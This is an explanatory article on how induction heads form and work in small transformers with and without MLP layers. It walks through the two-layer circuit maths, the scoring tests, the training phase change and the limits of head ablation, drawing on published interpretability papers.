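# Induction head formation in attention-only transformers and in transformers with MLP layers

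## Transformers with and without MLP layers, and what induction heads do

Induction heads are components of transformer language models that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a passage contains the pair A B and A later appears again, an induction head raises the probability that B comes next. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic named these heads in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They found them in very small transformers without MLP layers, one of the two standard kinds of layer in ordinary language models. The most exact knowledge of induction heads therefore comes from models that differ from the ones people use, and experiments are needed to show how much of it applies to ordinary models.

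### How a transformer predicts the next token

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training runs the model over a large body of text and adjusts its weights (also called parameters) so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The error is measured by the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, in units called nats. The loss on a token is 0.69 nats if the model gave the right token a probability of one half, 4.6 nats if it gave it one chance in a hundred, and about 11.1 nats if it gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 65,536.

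A transformer represents each token as a vector of d numbers, where d is the width of the model. This vector is the initial value of the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, an output map called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary token. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. Raising one token's logit while the others stay fixed raises that token's probability.

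Attention layers move information from one position to another. Each contains several parallel attention heads. For every token, a head computes a query, a key and a value, which are all short vectors. It compares the current token's query with the keys of the current and all earlier tokens, and softmax turns the comparisons into attention weights that add up to one. The head then averages the value vectors using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the residual stream at the current position. The queries and keys form the head's QK circuit, which determines where it attends. The values and output matrix form its OV circuit, which determines what it writes given where it attends. Elhage and colleagues stress that one can study the two circuits separately.

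A multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream vector by a matrix that expands it, usually to four times its width, applies a non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies by a second matrix to bring it back to width d. The numbers in the middle are the layer's neurons. Because the layer has no access to other positions, it cannot detect a repetition on its own. It could affect induction only indirectly, by transforming information that attention heads have already brought to its position and that heads in later layers then use.

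Layer normalisation keeps training stable. Before a layer reads the residual stream, the model subtracts the vector's average, divides by the spread of its entries, and applies a learned scale and offset. Elhage and colleagues leave layer normalisation out of their equations because every step except the division is a fixed operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weights, and the division only multiplies the whole vector by a single number.

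### What goes when the MLP layers go

An attention-only transformer keeps the embeddings, attention layers and output map, but has no MLP layers. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard count of weights, which ignores small terms such as offsets and normalisation. In a model of width d, an attention layer has four d × d matrices across all its heads, for queries, keys, values and outputs, making 4d² weights. An MLP layer with the usual fourfold expansion has one d × 4d matrix and one 4d × d matrix, making 8d² weights. Removing the MLP therefore removes two thirds of the weights in each layer. The right-hand column below gives the counts for a width of 768.

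| Part of one layer | Weights at width d | Weights at d = 768 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 4d² | 2,359,296 |
| MLP | 8d² | 4,718,592 |
| Both | 12d² | 7,077,888 |

The small models in the best-known comparison, from *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), have a width of 768. Olsson and colleagues trained transformers of one to six layers, with and without MLPs, all with twelve heads per layer. The formula gives about 42.5 million layer weights for six layers with MLPs, which agrees with the 42 million they list for a separate six-layer model of the same width. Without MLPs, six layers have about 14.2 million. The token embeddings are the same size in both versions.

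The two versions have the same depth, width and number of heads, but the model with MLPs has three times as many weights in its layers. Any difference in behavior could therefore come from the MLPs' non-linear processing or from the extra capacity, and comparing the two models directly cannot separate these causes. Similar behavior despite the size difference would be harder to attribute to the choice of models.

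Removing the MLP layers also changes what kind of function the model computes. In an attention-only model, the softmax inside attention and the division in layer normalisation are the only non-linear steps before the logits. If we record every head's attention pattern on some text and hold those patterns fixed, the logits are, up to the rescaling from normalisation, a sum of one part from the current token alone and further parts from the heads. Only the heads' parts can carry information from earlier tokens. With MLP layers, the logits no longer split into such a sum, because a head can change the input to a later MLP layer, and the effect of that change depends on what the other heads have added to that input.

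### Why researchers study attention-only models

Elhage and colleagues gave two reasons for leaving out the MLPs. First, an earlier project had traced the workings of an image-recognition network in detail, but that network had no attention heads, so its methods did not cover them. Studying heads in isolation allowed a cleaner mathematical account. Second, the group had made much less progress in understanding MLP layers. They had found it hard even to form hypotheses about what individual neurons do, except for some near the start of the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. They called the omission "a major weakness of our work". In a follow-up note of February 2023, Chris Olah, one of the group, still considered it the paper's biggest weakness.

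Elhage and colleagues gave reasons to expect results from attention-only models to apply to complete transformers. They argued that heads in a complete transformer still read from and write to a shared residual stream, so they can still interact directly with one another, and that some circuits in complete models seem to consist mainly of attention. They also reported induction heads in large models. But they argued that one can understand less than a third of a complete model by looking at attention alone, because MLP layers hold two thirds of the weights and many of the heads in the remaining third interact with MLP layers.

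*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025), a later paper that uses a synthetic task, gives a different reason for leaving out MLP layers. It trains a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each, to label a query item from the item-label pairs that precede it, and omits the MLPs because they are "neither necessary nor useful for the task at hand". This is a fair claim about this one task if the model solves it without them, but a model with MLP layers may still learn to use them even when the task does not strictly require them.

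Induction heads remain a standard worked example in the field. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), uses them as a case study three times, in discussing feature extraction, circuit discovery and learning dynamics.

### How to tell whether a head is an induction head

In the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", treating each word as one token, an induction head at the second "cat" attends to "sat", the word after the first "cat", and raises the logit of "sat". If the text does continue with "sat", the same head can then attend to "on", helping to reproduce the whole phrase.

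The sentence illustrates induction well but is a poor test for an induction head. A head might attend to "sat" simply because it is a plausible word after "cat", regardless of what came earlier in the passage. Elhage and colleagues found similar heads in one-layer models. These heads attend to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next and copy them. To exclude that explanation, Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The model can't learn from its training data which random token should follow which, so it has to use the earlier part of the sequence to predict the repeat.

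Their definition has two parts, each with its own score, and each score is an average over ten examples.

The prefix-matching score measures how much a head attends to tokens that immediately followed earlier occurrences of the current token. The test draws 25 random tokens, excluding the most and least common ones, repeats the sequence four times and puts a start-of-sequence token in front. The score is the average attention weight that the head places on those following tokens, calculated over all positions where the current token has occurred before. It depends on the QK circuit.

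The copying score measures what the head writes, and so depends on the OV circuit. The test uses 25 random tokens without the repetition. It passes the head's output directly through the unembedding to find its effect on each logit, subtracts the mean effect, and sets negative values to zero so that only increases count. It then calculates the share of the total increase, over the tokens in the sample, that falls on the token the head is attending to, and rescales this to run from −1 to 1. Olsson and colleagues accidentally left out a start-of-sequence token that they meant to include in this test as well, which made some heads' scores too low.

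An induction head needs to do well on both prefix matching and copying. Copying alone is common and does not show that a head is an induction head. In a one-layer attention-only model, Elhage and colleagues judged ten of the twelve heads to be copying heads by a measure based on their weights, although one-layer models of this kind form no induction heads. Prefix matching alone is not enough either. In their full-scale models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a small number of heads that attend to the right place but lower the logit of the token there. Heads' scores fall along a continuum, with a clear group far above chance but no natural cut-off.

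Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour partly because they judged the alternative, recognising the heads from their weight matrices, to be much more complicated in large models with MLPs than in the attention-only models of earlier work. They wanted a definition that applied to every model they had. Anyone can run the same behavioural test on any transformer. Tom Lieberum applied it to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, which both have MLP layers, and found likely induction heads, mostly from the middle layers onward.

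A high score shows that a head performs induction, but not how. In small attention-only models, the two scores agree well with measurements taken directly from the weights, so the behaviour is good evidence of the mechanism. In models with MLPs, inferring the mechanism from the behaviour requires separate evidence. Olsson and colleagues saw signs that GPT-2 has a second way of producing the same behaviour, which relies on information about token positions.

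### Two meanings of in-context learning

Interest in induction heads owes a great deal to a proposed link with in-context learning, and researchers use that term for two different things.

The better-known meaning of in-context learning is few-shot learning, which drew wide attention with OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020. A user puts a few examples of a task in the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model does the same task for a new word without any change to its weights. Researchers measure success by accuracy on the task.

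The other meaning is that a model predicts tokens better when more text comes before them. Kaplan and colleagues found that, for a model of fixed size, the loss fell roughly as a power law in the token's position within a context of 1,024 tokens. This meaning doesn't require a particular task. It includes, for example, a name in a news story becoming easier to predict after it has appeared once.

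Olsson and colleagues adopted the second meaning because it is more general and does not require choosing particular tasks, though they acknowledge that it does not isolate specific behaviours. A head that copies repeated names may lower the loss on much ordinary text but help little with a translation prompt in which no answer has appeared before. Evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in one sense is therefore not automatically evidence that they drive it in the other.

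Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning in the second sense with an in-context learning score, which is the loss at the 500th token minus the loss at the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model with an average loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 nats at the 500th has a score of −0.4. A more negative score means that the model gains more from the additional context. (At one point they reverse the subtraction and report the score as positive.) The positions are somewhat arbitrary, and other choices did not change their conclusions. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify a text's language and document type, and the 500th token is near the end of the 512-token passages they used.

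Because the score is a difference, it doesn't change when a model improves equally at both positions. If a model's loss falls by 0.5 nats at both the 50th and the 500th token, the model is far better but its score is the same. Two models with equal scores may therefore differ widely in ability, and may even use different mechanisms to get their gains from context.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in this sense, in transformers of every size. They rated their evidence as strong and causal for small attention-only models, medium and causal for small models with MLP layers, and medium and only correlational for large models. The weaker evidence for models with MLP layers leaves three questions. Do these models go through the same phase change, the short early period of training in which induction heads form and the in-context learning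 score improves sharply? When a head in such a model passes both tests, is the circuit behind it the one known from attention-only models? Which findings from small models, with or without MLP layers, carry over to full language models?

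## How the induction circuit works in a two-layer attention-only model

Elhage and colleagues described exactly how induction heads work in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. Comparing induction heads in models with and without MLP layers requires at least one such description. They started with a model that has no layers and added one layer at a time. Most of their models have a width of 768 and twelve heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

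### From word pairs to skip-trigrams

Write the token at position i as a one-hot vector t(i), which has one entry per vocabulary token, all zero except for a 1 at the token in question. With W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix, a model with no layers computes

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i)

The product W_U W_E is a table with one entry for each pair of current and next tokens. Its entries don't depend on earlier tokens, so training can at best make it approximate bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows each other token in the training data. The same product appears in every deeper transformer as the direct path from the embedding to the output. It doesn't have to hold the whole bigram table there, because other parts of the model predict some of it. Elhage and colleagues found that it often represents pairs that general grammatical rules don't predict,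 such as "Barack" followed by "Obama".

Now add one attention layer. Let a(i, j) be the attention weight that a head at position i places on position j, and let W_OV be the product of the head's output and value matrices. The logits become

logits(i) = W_U W_E t(i) + sum over heads and positions j of a(i, j) · W_U W_OV W_E t(j)

Multiplying out the product of a transformer's layers gives a sum in which each term is one route from an input token to the logits. Elhage and colleagues call this path expansion. A head's OV table gives the effect of an attended token on every logit. The attention weights come from the QK table, which gives the score between any current token and any earlier token. Before the softmax, the score from position i to position j is t(i)ᵀ W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E t(j), where W_QK combines the head's query and key matrices.

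A head of this kind links an earlier token, the current token and the next one, a pattern Elhage and colleagues call a skip-trigram. In "keep … in mind", the head attends from "in" back to "keep" and raises the logit of "mind". Because the head stores the pattern in two separate tables, it makes characteristic errors. Attending to "keep" has the same effect on the logits whatever the current token is, so a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

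One-layer models learn a trick that comes close to induction. Many tokenisers have a single token for " Ralph" with a space in front, but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". Some heads attend from "R" back to an earlier " Ralph" and raise the logit of "alph". This lets the model complete a repeated word, but only if its weights already link that word's fragments.

These tables have limits as a way to read a model. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, one table has about 2.5 billion entries. Attention weights must also sum to one, so more attention to one token leaves less for the others, and a head's effect can depend on combinations of earlier tokens that no list of skip-trigrams captures exactly. Large entries also do not always matter. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, a later note in the same series, examines a one-layer model with an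 MLP. For the token "IN", the largest entry in the direct path raises the logit of "utions", although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. The model represents thousands of tokens in 256 dimensions, so it cannot set each entry independently, and some large entries are by-products. Removing the least effective 70% of the multiplied-out weights raised the loss by only 0.01 nats.

### What a second layer adds

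In the sequence A B … A, an induction head at the second A has to attend to B because the token before B was A. A head in the first layer cannot do this, because its score for a position depends only on the current token, the token at that position and perhaps the distance between them, not on the token just before the attended one. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* describes the same obstacle in terms of B and the second A, which share no information at the start. Theorists have since made this limit on one-layer models precise.

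A second layer only adds more heads for skip-trigrams unless its heads use the first layer's output. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) defines three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output. In Q-composition, the output enters the later head's queries, and in K-composition, it enters the keys. Both change where the later head attends. In V-composition, the output enters the values, which changes what information the later head moves. Two heads joined by V-composition act like one additional head, which Elhage and colleagues call a virtual attention head.

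The induction circuit in its simplest form needs only K-composition. Suppose that a first-layer head attends from every position entirely to the position before it, and write P for its OV matrix. Leaving out the other first-layer heads, the residual stream at position j after the first layer is

x(j) = W_E t(j) + P W_E t(j−1)

The residual stream x(i) at each position i now holds the token there and a transformed copy of the preceding token. A second-layer head with QK matrix M computes the score x(i)ᵀ M x(j). Each x is the sum of these two parts, so the score expands into four terms.

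| What the term compares | Matrix between the two tokens | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Current token and attended token | W_Eᵀ M W_E | None |
| Current token and the token before the attended one | W_Eᵀ M P W_E | K |
| Token before the current one and attended token | W_Eᵀ Pᵀ M W_E | Q |
| Token before the current one and token before the attended one | W_Eᵀ Pᵀ M P W_E | Q and K |

Induction needs the pure K-composition term. Elhage and colleagues write it as Id ⊗ A(previous token) ⊗ W. Here Id, the identity, means that the query uses the token at its own position. A(previous token) is the attention pattern that moves information one step forward on the key side, and W = W_Eᵀ M P W_E determines how the two tokens combine into a score. If W gives high scores to identical tokens and low scores to different ones, the head attends to whatever followed earlier copies of the current token. (An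 MLP layer between the two attention layers would let the key depend on the preceding token in a non-linear way as well.)

*Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes the matrix P as a remapping that turns the embedding of A into a different vector before the previous-token head adds it at B. M can then respond to the remapped vector alone. Without the remapping, a key that contained A could mean either that A is at this position or that A came just before it, and the induction head would attend to earlier copies of A as well as to the tokens after them.

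In some two-layer models, Elhage and colleagues also saw a more elaborate version, in which a first-layer head attends slightly further back than the previous token. They presumed that this head contributes a term of the form A(previous token) ⊗ A(two tokens back) ⊗ W, which compares the token before the current one with the token two places before the attended one. Adding this term to the basic one favours places where the last two tokens match.

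A different circuit can produce the same attention pattern by Q-composition. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) describes a first-layer head that attends from the second A to the first A and copies the first A's position. The later head then uses that position, shifted forward by one, as its query and attends to the token there. This requires position information in the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues' models add position information only to the queries and keys, so their induction heads cannot work this way.

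### The sequence A B C A, worked through

Suppose the vocabulary has three tokens, A, B and C, and the sequence is A B C A. W is 5 times the identity matrix, so a match scores 5 and a mismatch scores 0, and we ignore the other terms. The first A has no predecessor, so we set its shifted key to zero. (In a real model the first position can attend only to itself, which is one reason to put a special start token there.) The attention scores from the last A are as follows.

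| Position | Token | Token before it | Score | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | None | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | B | A | 5 | 98.0% |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.7% |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.7% |

The softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. For B this gives e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3) = 148.4 / 151.4, or about 98%. If the keys had not been shifted, the same W would have matched A with A, giving positions 1 and 4 nearly 50% each and B less than 1%.

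The OV circuit then converts the attention weights into changes in the logits. Suppose the OV table W_U W_OV W_E is 4 times the identity, so that full attention to a token would raise its logit by 4. The head adds 0.98 × 4 = 3.92 to the logit of B, 0.03 to that of C and 0.05 to that of A, which occurs at two positions with small attention weights. If the direct path gives all three tokens the same logit, the head raises the probability of B from one third to 96%.

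The calculation gives the same numbers for any pair of tokens A and B, which is why an induction head can repeat a sequence of random tokens. If A has appeared twice before, the head divides its attention between the tokens that followed it. In A B A C A, B and C each receive about 49.5% of the attention from the final A, so the head in effect counts how often each token followed A in this text.

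This example makes the circuit look more accurate than it would be in a real model, for two reasons. First, the example has only four positions. With 499 non-matching positions instead of three, a score of 5 would give B only 23% of the attention, and getting back to 98% would take a score of about 10. Second, W in a real model cannot be a multiple of the identity, because it passes through keys of 64 numbers and so has a rank of at most 64, while the vocabulary has some 50,000 tokens. The matching is therefore approximate, and some pairs of different tokens will score well by accident. When nothing in the text matches, the heads that Elhage and colleagues studied mostly attend to the start token and move very little information from it.

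### Checking the account against the weights

If this account is correct, both the matching matrix W and the OV table of a trained model should map tokens to themselves. Elhage and colleagues tested this with eigenvalues. If a matrix turns a nonzero vector v into λv, then λ is the eigenvalue for v. A positive eigenvalue of the OV table means that some combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination. A positive eigenvalue of W means that some combination scores highly against itself. In the worked example, every eigenvalue of W is 5 and every eigenvalue of the OV table is 4. A random matrix has about as many positive as negative eigenvalues. A matrix can therefore be summarised by the sum of its eigenvalues divided by the sum of their absolute values, which is near 0 for a random matrix and 1 when every eigenvalue is positive.

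All the induction heads in the two-layer model were at the extreme positive end for both matrices. Elhage and colleagues considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because of their strong K-composition. They answered that strong composition gives no reason to expect positive eigenvalues, because the product could be just as large with mixed signs. That seems right for W, and the selection did not involve the OV circuit.

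Positive eigenvalues do not guarantee copying. The 2 × 2 matrix with rows (−1, 2) and (−3, 4) has eigenvalues 1 and 2, so it gets a perfect summary value, but its top left entry is negative, so the first token lowers its own logit. Elhage and colleagues knew of such cases and treated the test as strong evidence of copying, but not proof. They also looked at how often a token raises its own logit more than any other, and at the diagonal entries, with similar results.

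The eigenvalue test applies to heads that already seem to take part in induction. To find which heads work together, Elhage and colleagues measured composition between every pair of heads in different layers. For each pair, they multiplied the relevant matrices, compared the size of the product with the sizes of its factors, then subtracted the value that random matrices would give. The only substantial composition they found was K-composition between one first-layer head and a few second-layer heads.

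That picture was too simple. In the group's later correction, Chris Olah traced the error to a software library. Multiplying two matrices in the opposite order leaves the eigenvalues of the product unchanged, apart from extra zeros, so the library swapped the order to avoid handling huge matrices. It did the same when computing the Frobenius norm, a measure of size (the square root of the sum of the squared entries), which the swap can change. The faulty measure happened to respond strongly to the link between a previous-token head and an induction head and to screen out most others. In the corrected diagram, that link is as strong as before, but other composition also appears. Two of the induction heads also use a first-layer head that attends to the last several tokens.

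The other open question was how much V-composition matters, since virtual heads could each have little effect but a large effect together. To test this, Elhage and colleagues saved the attention patterns from a normal run and reran the model with those patterns fixed, first allowing only the direct path, then adding heads acting singly, then adding pairs of heads in sequence. Adding the pairs lowered the loss only slightly. Among the heads acting singly, those in the second layer mattered most. This result comes from one small model, and Elhage and colleagues expected virtual heads to matter more in larger ones.

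### Replacing heads with idealised versions

A theory of a head can match its weights and still leave out much of what the head does on real text. In a replication printed with the article by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, reported that two-layer attention-only models reliably formed previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, often one of each. To test how much the theory left out, the group replaced a head's attention scores with an idealised pattern and measured how much of the increase in loss from removing the head this recovered. If removing the head raises the loss by 0.10 nats and using the idealised pattern raises it by only 0.01, the pattern has recovered 90% of the increase.

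For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to the first token and to the token after an exact earlier match recovered about 65%. Adding two-token matches, so that A B C … A B leads to C, recovered a further 10%, leaving about a quarter unexplained. Scherlis also found that the induction head's OV circuit copies tokens with some blurring between similar meanings. The previous-token head moved its information into a new part of the residual stream, and the induction head's QK circuit mapped it back to the usual token embedding, much as the remapping in *Birth of a Transformer* requires.

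Redwood later applied a stricter test, described in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Wherever a theory claims that some input to a head does not matter, the experimenters replace that input with its value on an unrelated text. If the claim is true, the loss should stay the same. The model had two induction heads, and the test counted only predictions made after certain tokens, chosen because repetition tends to help prediction after them. The loss on these predictions was 0.160 with the heads intact, and feeding both heads an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The table gives the share of this 0.053 difference recovered under each version of the theory, first for the queries, keys and values separately and then for all three together.

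| Version of the theory | Queries | Keys | Values | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple circuit | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds typical attention of all first-layer heads to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Extends queries and keys to the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Treats heads that attend to copies of the current token as if they attended to the token itself | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

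How much the 35% counts against the simple circuit depends on the reason for the shortfall. The largest gap is in the queries, which the theory derives from the current token's embedding alone. Several first-layer heads attend to the current token, or to earlier copies of it, and add their own versions of that token to the residual stream, which the induction heads also use. The query therefore still mainly represents the current token, but this information arrives by several routes, and removing all but one lowers performance. The need for three tokens instead of one changes the theory more, because it means that the heads match longer stretches of text. Also accounting for the previous-token head's irregular behaviour around quotation marks, after "a" and "an", and at full stops and the word "to" brought the total to 89%.

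These percentages are not comparable with the 65% and 75% in Scherlis's replication, which used a different model and changed only where a head attends. The later experiment changed what the head reads when it forms its queries, keys and values. Together, the two experiments support the account that K-composition is the core of the circuit, but the minimal version with one previous-token head and one exact match describes real heads only roughly, even in models without MLP layers.

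### Why the logits split into a sum

What makes it feasible to test these models in such detail is that, with the attention patterns fixed, their logits are a sum. For two layers, path expansion gives its terms, up to layer normalisation:

logits = direct path + each head acting alone + each pair of a first-layer and a second-layer head

With twelve heads per layer, there are 1 + 24 + 144 = 169 terms. The 144 pairs are the virtual heads, which contribute little in the model Elhage and colleagues studied. Olsson and colleagues point out that removing a head while keeping all attention patterns fixed is the same as subtracting every term that contains it. This equivalence does not hold in models with MLP layers.

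Layer normalisation limits this result but does not invalidate it. It rescales all the terms at a position by the same number, but removing a head changes that number. If two heads have similar effects, the rescaling can partly compensate for the loss of one, and the test then understates the importance of each.

Fixing the attention patterns also hides part of the circuit. In the sequence A B C A, if the previous-token head is removed while the patterns stay fixed, the induction head still attends to B and still adds 3.92 to its logit. If the patterns can change, all four attention scores fall to 0 and each position receives 25% of the attention. The induction head then adds 1 to the logits of B and C and 2 to the logit of A, and the probability of B drops from 96% to 21%. Summing over heads with fixed patterns therefore attributes the prediction to the induction head, even though it depends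 just as much on the previous-token head.

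## The phase change compared in models with and without MLPs

In an attention-only model, researchers can identify the induction circuit from the weights. Olsson and colleagues could not do this for models with MLP layers, so they compared how the two kinds of model change during training. If MLP layers affect how models acquire induction, the effect should appear in the loss, in the scores of individual heads, or in how much worse a model predicts without one of its heads.

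### The matched training runs

The comparison uses the group's twelve small models, one with MLP layers and one without at each depth from one to six layers. All twelve have a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens and a context window of 8,192 tokens. Each model trained for 10,000 steps on about 10 billion tokens. The group saved a snapshot every 50 steps, or about every 50 million tokens, for a total of 200 per model.

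The training text came from filtered web pages, internet books and several smaller collections, and about 10% of it was Python code. The group trained all twelve models on the same text in the same order, without repeating any of it. The group also trained a second set of small models, again with and without MLPs, on internet books alone.

At every snapshot, they measured the loss on the same 10,000 passages of 512 tokens and computed the heads' prefix-matching scores. They also removed heads one at a time and measured the loss again.

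### What the two kinds of model have in common

Neither one-layer model forms induction heads or goes through a phase change, and their in-context learning scores never improve much. Every model with two or more layers goes through a phase change, with or without MLPs. The models trained only on books follow the same pattern.

Before the phase change, the loss at the 500th token is less than 0.15 nats below the loss at the 50th. Afterwards the gap is about 0.4 nats, and it stays there for the rest of training. A gap of 0.4 nats means that the probability the model gives the right token is, on a geometric average, about 1.5 times (e^0.4) as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. For a gap of 0.15 nats the factor is 1.16. More than three quarters of the final gap opens during the phase change, and the induction heads' prefix-matching scores jump at the same time.

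The overall loss curve has a visible bump in this period, where the loss falls more steeply than just before or after. This is the only part of the curve that is not convex. Among the small models, it is also where the deeper models' loss first separates from the one-layer model's.

Olsson and colleagues compared the models' predictions on the opening of *Harry Potter* before and after the phase change. Most of the changes involved repeated tokens. The models became much better at completing "The Dursleys" when the name had already appeared. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head would cause both changes.

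To compare the models on more than one passage, the group took one token from each of the 10,000 passages and recorded each snapshot's loss on every token. These losses make each snapshot a point in a 10,000-dimensional space, and principal component analysis finds the directions in which the points vary most. The analysis covered all twelve models together, so models with and without MLPs appear on the same two axes. The deeper models follow similar paths and turn sharply during the phase change, while the one-layer models do not turn. The similar paths are good evidence that models with and without MLPs get better and worse at predicting the same sorts of token. However, the two axes leave out most of the detail, so two models could still differ in directions the plot does not show.

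The matching in-context learning scores are weaker evidence than they look. After the phase change, the score is about the same in every model the group measured, from two layers up to 13 billion parameters. Since the score hardly changes over that range of sizes, it probably wouldn't show a difference due to the MLP layers either.

### When the phase change happens

Olsson and colleagues place the phase change between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens in the main text, but between about 1 and 3 billion in the description of the small models.

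The later dates seem to be a rough figure for all the models together, including much larger ones with only 14 or 15 snapshots. Those snapshots are at steps that double each time, with one at 2.15 billion tokens and the next at 4.3 billion if the number of tokens per step stays the same, so they cannot date the change precisely. The earlier dates refer specifically to the small models, which have about 40 snapshots between 1 and 3 billion tokens. The earlier dates also fit better with how the group described a change to the small models' training. It reduced weight decay, a pressure that keeps weights small, at about 5 billion tokens and described this as well after the phase change, which would be wrong if the phase change lasted until 5 billion tokens. The 1 to 3 billion figure is therefore better for comparing models with and without MLPs.

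The choice of dates also affects whether the phase change overlaps with warm-up, the standard practice of gradually raising the learning rate, which sets the size of each training update. Warm-up lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. A phase change starting at 2.5 billion tokens would come after it, and the main text describes the two as unrelated. But if the phase change started at 1 billion tokens, the two would overlap, as noted in the description of the small models.

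### Removing one head at a time

Similar timing does not show that induction heads cause the improvement in context use, so the group tested this with more than 50,000 ablations across the small models. In each pattern-preserving ablation, they saved every head's attention pattern from a normal run, then reran the model on the same text with those patterns fixed and one head's output set to zero. The test leaves out a head's effect on where later heads attend, so it understates the importance of previous-token heads.

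Olsson and colleagues measured the effect of removing a head in two ways. One is the change in the in-context learning score. The other is how much of the phase change the removal undoes, calculated from the losses on 10,000 tokens. Suppose the phase change lowers the loss on "leys" in "Dursleys" by 0.3 nats and raises the loss on "Potter" by 0.4. On these two tokens, the phase change is the vector (−0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. If removing a head raises the loss on "leys" by 0.15 and lowers the loss on "Potter" by 0.2, its effect is the vector (0.15, −0.2), which points in the opposite direction and is half as long, so the removal undoes half the phase change.

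In the small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing most other heads improved the in-context learning score. The group attributes this to the model's ability to predict some tokens from either general knowledge or earlier text. When an ablation damages general knowledge, the context compensates for more of the damage late in a passage than early on, so the gap in loss between early and late tokens widens.

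Removing induction heads also reduced in-context learning in the models with MLPs. Olsson and colleagues took this as clear evidence that the heads contribute, but only as suggestive evidence that they are the main source.

### Why ablation proves less with MLPs

In an attention-only model, a pattern-preserving ablation subtracts the head's terms from the logits, apart from the rescaling in layer normalisation. Effects on the loss don't add up exactly, because the loss is not a linear function of the logits, though Olsson and colleagues call the relationship almost linear. In a model with MLP layers, the effect of removing one head can depend on the other heads' outputs.

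A single neuron is enough to show the problem. Suppose two heads supply the numbers a and b, both equal to 1, and removing a head sets its number to 0. The neuron applies ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. The table compares a plain sum with two ways an MLP layer could combine the numbers.

| Result computed from a and b | Both heads | Only one head | Neither head | Two single drops added | Drop when both go |
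|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ReLU(a + b − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

For the plain sum, the effects of ablating each head separately add up to the effect of ablating both. The neuron ReLU(a + b − 1) needs both heads. Ablating either one lowers the result from 1 to 0, so the separate effects add up to 2, although ablating both heads lowers the result by only 1. The combination 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) needs at least one head, so ablating either one alone has no effect, but ablating both lowers the result by 1.

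Olsson and colleagues themselves note that an MLP mechanism may normally use two heads but work reasonably well with one. They also point out that removing a head can break a neuron by shifting its input, even if the head has no meaningful role. In the neuron ReLU(a + b − 1), suppose that b is 1 on every text while a varies between 0 and 1. The neuron then outputs a. The head that supplies b carries no information about the text, but setting b to 0 makes the neuron output 0 on every text. Replacing b with its average over many texts would leave the neuron's output unchanged, which is one reason researchers often prefer averages to zeros in such tests. Using averages would not help when one head can back up the other, since the mechanism would still work reasonably well with the remaining head.

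Removing several heads together would reveal such backups. The group removed only one head at a time.

### Where the two kinds of model differ

The clearest difference is where the induction heads form. In attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In models with MLPs, their location varies with the model's depth, and at five and six layers most of them are in the second-to-last layer. Olsson and colleagues don't explain the difference. One possibility is that later layers in models with MLPs use what the induction heads write, which would make it an advantage to form in an earlier layer. The group suggests something similar for a head that helps with translation in a much larger model, where the head's output does not always directly raise the logit of the right word. But they did not test this idea in the small models.

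The other differences each concern a single model, and the group lists them as unexplained.

| Model | Unexplained observation |
|---|---|
| Four layers, with MLPs | Ablation effects are much less concentrated in a few heads than in any other model |
| Six layers, with MLPs | The loss spikes during training |
| Six layers, with MLPs | Removing one induction head has the opposite effect on the in-context learning score from removing the others |
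| Six layers, attention-only | A head that is not an induction head develops in the second half of training, and removing it looks like undoing the phase change |

The flat ablation effects in the four-layer model could mean that many heads contribute to the same behavior. They could also mean that when one head is removed, others compensate through the MLP layers, as in the last row of the neuron table. Ablating one head at a time cannot distinguish these explanations.

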